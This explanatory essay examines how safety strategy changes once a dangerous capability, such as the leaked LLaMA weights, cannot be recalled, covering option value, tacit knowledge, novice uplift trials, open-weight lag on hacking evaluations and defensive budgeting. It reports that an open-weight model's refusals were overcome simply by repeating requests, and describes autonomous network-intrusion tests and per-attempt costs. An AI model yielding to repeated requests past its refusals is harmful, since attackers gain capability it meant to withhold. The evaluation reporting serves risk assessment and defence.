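# How safety strategy should adapt when a dangerous capability can no longer be contained

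## What it means for a restriction to fail for good

Governments, companies and laboratories usually manage a dangerous capability by limiting who can get it. For example, a developer keeps an AI model on its own servers, or a state licenses exports and classifies research. These limits can be worth having even if a few people get around them. But some fail completely and permanently, because copies are easy to make and nobody can find them all. Safety planners then have to assume that almost anyone who wants the capability has it.

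An early example in AI is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta invited researchers to apply for access, said it would decide case by case, and attached a noncommercial licence. Approved applicants could download the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. About a week after applications opened, someone posted the whole package on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a link through which users copy a file directly from one another's machines. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March. Members of the board were soon saying that they had LLaMA running at home, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and Meta did not deny the leak.

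Meta (2023) tried to get the weights back by sending a copyright notice on 20 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a repository called "llama-dl". Users had copied that repository so many times that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. But a torrent has no central host to receive a notice, and neither does a copy on a private disk. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

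The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) confirms the senators' point about copies, explaining that there is no way to roll back every existing copy once weights are available for public download. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A company that serves a model from its own computers can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a developer whose weights are public can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch. Licences do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's later open models although the licence forbade it.

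### The restriction is gone, the harm is not settled

A restriction can fail completely and irreversibly while the recorded harm is still minor, as happened with LLaMA. Three months after the leak, the misuse that the senators could cite was automated profiles and conversations on Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot, built on LLaMA, that gave wrong and troubling answers and soon went offline. The senators feared much worse, and three months is a short time to judge by.

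The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is irreversible in some sense. For a released capability, it is more useful to apply the word narrowly, to the loss of the power to withhold it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates this loss from the harm caused by misuse in a mathematical model of release decisions. In the model, misuse causes a continuing flow of harm, part of which shrinks as defenders gain capability relative to sophisticated attackers. The loss of recall is a separate, one-off penalty that covers only the damage that comes from copies being permanent.

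An *irreversible release* is the spread of a capability so widely, by copying or teaching, that nobody can withdraw it. The release need not be deliberate, since a theft or leak can have the same result. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (Open source is a stricter term that properly covers the training code and data as well.) Meta meant to restrict access to LLaMA, but after 3 March it was an open-weight model in practice, despite its licence.

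The work that remains after such a release is called *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm a capability does without changing the capability or its spread. The term comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which borrows it from climate policy, where cutting emissions is one job and coping with a warmer world is another. The paper traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. An irreversible release settles the first two steps and leaves the other three open to intervention.

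Their running example is a criminal who tries to steal an arms manufacturer's files by using AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to particular employees. The company can defend itself without anyone getting the AI model back. It can make its staff's names and addresses harder to find, so that fewer attacks start. It can train employees to spot the emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed. It can also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful to a foreign buyer.

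Bernardi and colleagues use *resilience* to mean society's capacity to adapt, while Bengio and colleagues also include absorbing a shock and recovering from it. The broader definition better fits the situation after a release, because some attacks will get through. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argues that societies should use this time to build defences rather than try to stop the spread indefinitely. The buffer applies to a *fixed capability*, meaning a set level of ability such as writing a working browser exploit, rather than to whatever the best system of the day can do. Reaching a fixed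 level gets cheaper, often quickly, even as the best systems get more expensive to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing; two years later the company Mosaic said it could deliver the same performance for a tenth of that. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year. That lead is a rough guide to how long a buffer lasts when nothing goes wrong, but a leak can cut a planned delay to days, as happened with LLaMA.

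The *offence-defence balance*, or how far a capability helps attackers compared with defenders, partly determines whether the buffer is long enough. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for weapons such as the machine gun. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extends it to knowledge, with examples that show how much the balance can vary. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Both disclosures were irreversible, but only the software maker could cheaply make the knowledge useless.

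### Objects, methods and the knowledge that something works

The model weights that leaked from Meta were an object, a file that anyone with suitable hardware can run without understanding how Meta produced it. A virus sample is also an object, but it is much harder to copy because keeping and growing it takes a laboratory.

Unlike an object such as a set of model weights, a method is useful only to someone with the skill, materials and time to carry it out. Examples are a training procedure for a model and a protocol for altering a pathogen. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. It still lost control of the capability when two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students did this partly to show that a malicious actor could do the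 same.

People can also learn that something is possible without learning how to do it. The physicist Henry Smyth thought this knowledge was what mattered most about the atomic bomb. He wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, which came out in August 1945, days after Hiroshima, and critics asked whether it gave away too much. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he answered that scientists everywhere already knew the basic principles by 1940, but not whether they would lead to a practical weapon. The bombing showed that they had: "This was the great disclosure, an atomic bomb could be made". His account left out major secrets, including the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge and an effect of xenon that nearly stopped the plutonium plant at Hanford. He thought published information and espionage had probably helped other countries little compared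 with the certainty that a bomb could work.

Smyth was defending his own work, and he conceded that nobody could really measure how much each source had contributed. His best evidence is the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built quickly even though the United States had released no official information on it. But spying, as well as confidence, could explain some of that speed. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that a demonstration removes the risk of years of expensive work leading nowhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, makes the same point more generally by separating data hazards, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared developer can work out the details alone.

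What is left to restrict depends on whether a method or a finished object has escaped. After Hiroshima, any country that wanted a bomb still needed what Smyth called "an enormous engineering and industrial effort", and other governments could watch for it or refuse to supply it. People who have only a method still need materials and practical skill, while those who have the object may need little else to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. Ready-made tools extend that group to people with hardly any skill. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a paper without code often prompts others to write the code, so an escaped method may soon become a usable tool.

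### What waiting is worth, before and after

There is a good argument for delaying a release, even for someone who is not especially timid. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. An owner who builds on a wild valley cannot undo it, but one who waits can learn more about the valley's worth and still build later. The advantage of waiting to learn before taking an irreversible step is called option value (strictly, quasi-option value).

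Suppose a developer thinks a model has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of enabling serious attacks. Releasing the weights brings a benefit of 100 if the model is harmless and a loss of 300 if it enables attacks. Releasing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which passes a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose a year of testing would settle the question, but the delay would reduce the benefit of releasing a harmless model to 90. A developer who waits will release the weights only if the model proves harmless, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is 52 more than releasing today.

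All of that gain comes from learning. A developer who waited a year, learned nothing and released anyway would expect 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, which is worse than releasing at once. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* both stress that the gain depends on learning, a condition that people who call for a pause do not always meet.

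The gain also depends on the capability staying out of circulation in the meantime. If there is an even chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model during the year, half of the expected loss of 60 occurs despite the restriction. Waiting is then worth 42, and its advantage over immediate release falls from 52 to 22. The advantage disappears if the chance of a rival release rises above about 87%. Commey models this erosion with a random waiting time before each group gets a substitute. The baseline assumes average waits of about 1.05 years for well-resourced adversaries and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a restriction can lose its value while still in force.

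Once the weights are out, holding back no longer has option value for that capability, because if the model is dangerous, attackers have it whether or not anyone has finished studying it. The money already spent on guarding it is no reason to go on guarding, since only future costs and benefits count. In the example, the expected loss is 60, so a defensive programme that costs 20 and halves the damage reduces the expected loss by 30 and is worth buying. Further study can still help to aim the defences, but delay now carries its own risk. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where the science may improve while governments wait, but the warming continues in the meantime.

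A restriction that has failed for one capability may still work for the next. If a stronger model is still only on its developer's servers, the developer can choose whether and when to release it, and the leak of a weaker model is no reason to do so. It is also a mistake to keep restricting a capability that can no longer be contained, as American officials arguably did with PGP, an encryption program that had spread abroad despite export controls.

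Whoever has to act after an irreversible release has several things to do, in roughly this order. They need to find out what has spread and who can use it, and then decide where defensive effort should go. Next, they need to choose which remaining restrictions to keep and how much to publish about the danger. They can then look for later steps that an attacker still has to take and that someone can control. Finally, they need to decide what to do where defence still cannot keep up.

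## Finding out what has spread and who can use it

A capability can be impossible to recall and still be out of most people's reach, as the atomic bomb was after Hiroshima. Planners therefore need to know more than whether it has "got out", and asking five narrower questions can help. Each "yes" adds possible attackers, though they may still lack other things they need.

| Question | Who joins the list if the answer is yes | What they still lack |
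|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders know that it works? | Governments and large organisations that would not have paid for a programme that might lead nowhere | The method, and the industry to carry it out |
| Is the method public? | Groups with specialists who can apply the method but could not have discovered it | Practical skill, materials, time |
| Is a working copy public? | People who can run the copy without knowing how anyone made it | Money for equipment or computing |
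| Is it cheap to run? | Small groups and individuals, who can now also afford to fail many times | The skill to direct it at a target |
| Can someone without training use it? | Almost anyone with a motive | Whatever the attack needs next, such as materials or a way in |

It may be getting easier to turn a published method into a working copy. An AI coding agent might now do the work that students did to rebuild GPT-2. Some developers of biological AI tools, which predict protein structures or design molecules, publish only a partial description, sometimes to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, built the evaluation and expects agents to get better at this. If they do,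 planners will have to treat a detailed description of a software tool as if it were the tool.

The question "Who has the skill?" should also be split up, because attackers differ in more than skill. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises AI developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes six attributes for describing attackers: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A cheaper model reduces the money an attacker needs, and a better one can make up for some missing knowledge, but neither gives a person working alone infrastructure such as a laboratory.

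The relevant defence also depends on the kind of attacker. In February 2026, as Zhang notes, the AI company Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme already has staff and buildings, so evidence that beginners fail in the laboratory does not show that it would fail too, and a defence that denies beginners supplies may not slow it down.

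### Forgetting how to build a bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi argued that the list of possible attackers can shrink as well as grow. They held that the world could uninvent even the bomb, in an important though qualified sense.

Their argument depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. Nuclear physics textbooks will survive, but much of the skill of turning physics into a weapon exists only in the people who have done it. If designers retire and nobody replaces them, a later generation will have to repeat something like the original invention.

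The history gives some support to MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for the importance of tacit knowledge. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that a spy at Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so not all of the four years is evidence for tacit knowledge.

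An American case avoids that difficulty. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, and its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one did not bring down the tower that held the device. Michael Dennis describes the case in the CIA's journal (*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, 2013) and adds that the national laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. However, the Livermore group was testing novel designs, which would have been risky for anyone.

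The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from Livermore. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons background to design a credible bomb from published sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The project was called the "Nth Country Experiment" because officials wondered which country would be next to get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the physicists could have calculations run on the laboratory's computers but dealt with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reactions could give them a hint. They finished a design after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory put it through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

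James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein is not convinced. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he observes that censors removed the parts of the report that would settle whether the design was sound, and that in the remaining fragments Livermore's own reviewers call the team's confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. He concludes that people should not cite the experiment as proof that designing a bomb is easy.

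Records released since then weaken his case a little. In his introduction to the classified briefings, Frank calls the experiment a success, according to the National Security Archive, and a State Department notice calls the design workable. But these are short verdicts from the laboratory and from an official whom the team had briefed, and the technical findings are still secret. Most likely, the design would have exploded with a force that the team could not predict well.

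Even a complete success would have left most of the problem unsolved, because the team built nothing. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant to produce bomb material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run it. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also started with the knowledge Smyth considered most important. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) quotes one of them recalling that their big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work".

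The two sides conflict less than they seem to. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about building weapons and trusting them to work, and they conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The Nth Country physicists showed at most that a small, very able group could recover the design on paper. So the spread of a capability can reverse only for the part that depends on practised skill, and only if everyone stops practising. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, which takes governments many years. Dennis's conclusion is more modest but more useful after a release, namely that a shortage of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme but makes early failures likelier and the whole effort slower and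 more expensive.

None of this offers much hope of uninventing an AI model, because a copy of the weights works as well after ten years on a disk as on the first day.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If most people can't use a public method because they lack practical skill, an AI model that coaches beginners might remove that obstacle. The largest direct test is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, these novices worked alone on five tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. The tasks ranged from handling small volumes of liquid to growing cells, and together they model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices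 got safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This comparison makes the trial useful for policy because it isolates what AI adds to the help that people already have (the idea behind *marginal risk*). The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

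AI made no visible difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and some harm. The AI group did get further into the work, with more people than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

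The headline result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The work was easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. But the trial probably also made AI look weaker than it now is, because the participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, and their models date from mid-2025, well over a year ago. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

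A later analysis of the participants' chat transcripts gives a more specific reason for caution. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also report that 2026 models advise more accurately. A beginner who follows correct advice can still ruin an experiment, and it would take another laboratory trial to learn how many would. But at least part of the barrier in 2025 was the models' inaccuracy, which developers were already working to reduce.

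On tasks that people do entirely at a computer, AI has already removed much of the barrier. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and even beat experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the AI users were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Partly trained people are therefore the group to watch first, but the trial by Hong and colleagues provides little evidence about them because it excluded almost everyone with laboratory training.

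### Measuring how far behind the public is

A person can also do all the work of breaking into a computer network at a computer, so a public copy matters most for hacking. Evaluators usually estimate how soon the public will have a capability from the *lag* of open-weight models behind closed ones. They test an open-weight model, look for the closed model that first did about as well, and count the months between their releases.

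AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, makes such a comparison using two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart compiled code. They range in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what needs ten years' experience. The second is a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole intrusion by itself. The one intrusion AISI describes in detail has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

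GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step intrusion, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The overall estimate of the lag is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI gives the narrow tasks more weight because it has many more of them. The simulated networks are easier to break into than well-defended real ones, because nobody is watching for intruders and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm.

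The models' built-in refusals barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison, sometimes refused a task, but the testers repeated the request until it complied.

AISI's cost figures also show how fast the price of a fixed capability can fall. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. The drop from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 was smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. A full attempt at a simulated intrusion cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. These figures are based on advertised prices, and what users pay may differ. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 21 attempts with GLM-5.2, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

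Hardware is also becoming less of a barrier. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2025, on its page *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models that came out a year or less earlier. When someone runs a model at home, no provider can notice misuse and close the account.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 can turn published security fixes into working attacks. But on its index of general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers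 find*.

These figures are closer than they look, and most of the differences have ordinary causes. The evaluators tested different models and skills in different months. Open-weight models seem to keep up better in short tasks than in long ones, where a model has to keep a plan coherent over many steps. Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. In the Lyptus study, one closed model could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (units of text) to work with, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million, so the ranking of models may change with the token limit. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

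The measured lag can also grow while open-weight models are improving, because closed models improve in jumps. A longer lag may therefore mean only that the last jump was large. Suppose closed models make one jump in February and a much larger one in April. An open-weight model that reaches the February level in June has a lag of four months. If a better one comes out in September but still falls short of the April level, its lag is seven months.

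That is one reason a past lag is a poor forecast, and the jump in this example resembles a real one. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI said its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Adding that estimate of 4 to 7 months to April anyway would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026, while the 2025 lag would put it between October 2026 and February 2027. Both calculations assume that open-weight developers can make the same jump and will still choose to publish the result, and that nobody steals or leaks the closed model first. It makes sense for defenders to plan for the short end of the range or a little earlier, because preparing too early wastes some money but preparing too late may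 let attackers in.

### Two common mistakes

People who skip these questions tend to make one of two mistakes. Some hear that a method is on the internet and conclude that everyone has it. That is nearly true of a file of model weights, but badly wrong for anything that takes hands-on skill. In the internet-only group in Boston, 71 of 76 people did not complete the core tasks, despite having the whole web, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. A state can have the same difficulty. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough material for two, and judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own programme. Assuming that everyone has a method leads people to abandon controls on materials and training that still work, or to approve a new release on the grounds that it adds nothing.

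The opposite mistake is to assume that a capability that is hard to use now will stay hard to use. An editorial in Nature that describes the possible uninvention of the bomb also reports a suggestion by British researchers that biology is instead getting easier, as skills get built into equipment. Dennis recounts that when the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Attackers may also need less skill than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warn that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills, and that their own profession risks relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

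Even specialists cannot reliably say where the difficulty lies. Before the Boston trial, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core tasks, about twice the actual figure. Yet the organisers had expected growing cells to be hard, because students traditionally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of that group managed it without one. Judgements about who can use a capability therefore need testing on real people wherever that is safe. They also need a date, and the test needs repeating when a stronger open-weight model or a better machine comes out.

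## How defensive priorities shift when access can no longer be limited

Once planners know who can use a capability, they have to decide where to spend money on protection. It helps to write the expected harm from deliberate misuse as a product of five numbers:

*expected harm = people willing to attack × share of them with access × chance that each attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

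Researchers who model AI risk use similar formulas. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage, then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. The adjustment is 1 for a model that anyone can use on the developer's servers, and it can rise above 1 for open weights because users can copy them, retrain them and remove the safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks in a year.

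The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a certain AI model to attack someone this year. Of those who have access, 10% try. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage. While the developer guards the model, 2% of the 1,000 still get access. Those 20 people make two attempts, and the expected harm is $10 million. Then the weights leak, and all 1,000 have access. They make 100 attempts, ten succeed, and the expected harm is $500 million.

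Now suppose that a defensive programme, such as faster software updates, can cut the success rate from 10% to 2%.

| | 2% have access | 100% have access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm if 10% of attempts succeed | $10 million | $500 million |
| Yearly harm if 2% of attempts succeed | $2 million | $100 million |
| What the programme saves | $8 million | $400 million |

If the programme costs $50 million a year, it is a poor buy before the leak but an excellent one afterwards, when fifty times as many people have access and the saving is fifty times larger. That ratio doesn't depend on the other three factors. Guarding the model to keep access at 2% was worth $490 million a year while it worked, but is worth nothing once everyone has a copy.

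The programme can be worth starting before the model leaks. If there is an even chance that the model will be public by the time the programme is ready, the expected saving is half of $8 million plus half of $400 million, or $204 million, about four times the cost.

### Where the formula misleads

The example treats the 980 newcomers as if they were just like the 20 people who had access before, but those 20 were probably more determined or skilled, since they got hold of the model while it was guarded. If the newcomers are half as likely to try and half as likely to succeed, the leak raises expected harm to about $130 million instead of $500 million. This difference between the groups also changes which defences are worth buying. Requiring a second login step, for example, may do little against a handful of experts but stop many beginners, so it becomes much more valuable when the beginners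 arrive.

The factors also affect one another. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate means fewer wasted attempts, which may attract more attackers. Defenders can benefit from the same effect, because lowering the success rate may deter some attackers. If cutting it to 2% also deters half the would-be attackers, the expected harm after the leak falls to $50 million instead of $100 million.

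AI also changes more than one factor at a time. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. No single factor explained most of the increase. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, with good reason. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. In the ninth, human experts also gave estimates, which implied a much larger increase in risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond.

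Averages are a poor guide to damage when it has no clear upper limit. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 costs $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion to the average damage per success, twenty times the $50 million in the example, but an estimate based on a few hundred successful attacks would probably miss it. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. With ten successful attacks a year, the annual chance of a trillion-dollar attack is about 1%, and with two it is about 0.2%.

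Even ordinary losses from cybercrime are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from a figure of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. They argue that the probabilities have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to trust the dollar totals. But even without exact probabilities, a defence that works against each attacker is worth more when there are more attackers, and money spent on a factor nobody can change is wasted.

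### Avoid, defend, remedy

The last three factors in the formula correspond roughly to the three kinds of adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues distinguish. *Avoidance* makes people less likely to attempt an attack, either by denying them something they need or by making punishment credible. *Defence* makes the attacks that people still attempt less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage from those that do succeed.

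One of their examples is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

| Factor | Kind of intervention | Examples for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Share with access | Controls on the AI model itself | None that can undo an irreversible release |
| Chance of an attempt | Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
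| Chance of success | Defence | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks through which operators warn one another |
| Damage per success | Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation for victims |

How well these measures work will depend on the attacker. Bernardi and colleagues note that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do, so the threat of prosecution may not deter them. In that case, more of the money should go to defence and remedy. Remedies also don't depend on predicting the attack correctly. A hospital generator, for example, is useful whether a storm or a cyberattack cuts the power.

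Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle for deciding which measures a society needs. First, the society identifies and assesses the risks. Next, it looks for possible responses and compares them. It may need to invent new ones, as engineers did with the airbag. Finally, it puts the best responses into practice, measures whether they work, and returns to assessing the risks that remain. The cycle can start before a capability has spread. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to secure infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to become widespread.

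The last step is often the slowest. It took decades to put measures against smoking in place after people widely understood the harm. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language introduction by one of the paper's authors, gives road safety as an example of success. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. A society can therefore adapt to a dangerous technology without taking it away from people. But cars had been common for decades by then, whereas a new hacking capability may reach the public within months.

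### How to divide the money

Planners also need a way to choose between these measures when they cannot afford them all. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) develops a rule for a much larger disaster, human extinction. It describes three layers of protection. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from happening, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* (used more narrowly here than in the rest of this section) allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The probability of extinction is *p = c × g × e*, where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience fails as well.

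The layers do not exactly match Bernardi's categories. Prevention includes access controls, avoidance and much of defence, because all of them can stop a catastrophe before it starts. Remedies belong mostly to response and resilience. In both frameworks, harm has to get past several obstacles in a row, so the same rule applies.

When a risk is the product of several probabilities, halving any one of them halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which one they can halve the most times for a given budget. A probability close to 100% is usually a bad choice. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than on trying to keep the damage local. After an irreversible release, the probability that people can get access to the capability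 is also close to 100%.

The best choice can change as defenders spend money. Suppose $20 million would either halve the success rate of attacks or reduce the damage per attack by a fifth. Starting from $500 million of expected harm, the first option leaves $250 million and the second $400 million, so defenders should begin by lowering the success rate. But once they have made the easy fixes, halving the success rate again might cost $200 million and save only $125 million. Reducing the damage would still cost $20 million and would now save $50 million. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all the layers, though a small budget may run out before it makes sense to switch from the best option. Their rule leaves out side effects between layers. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic could also slow research into a treatment.

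### Why lasting denial gets harder

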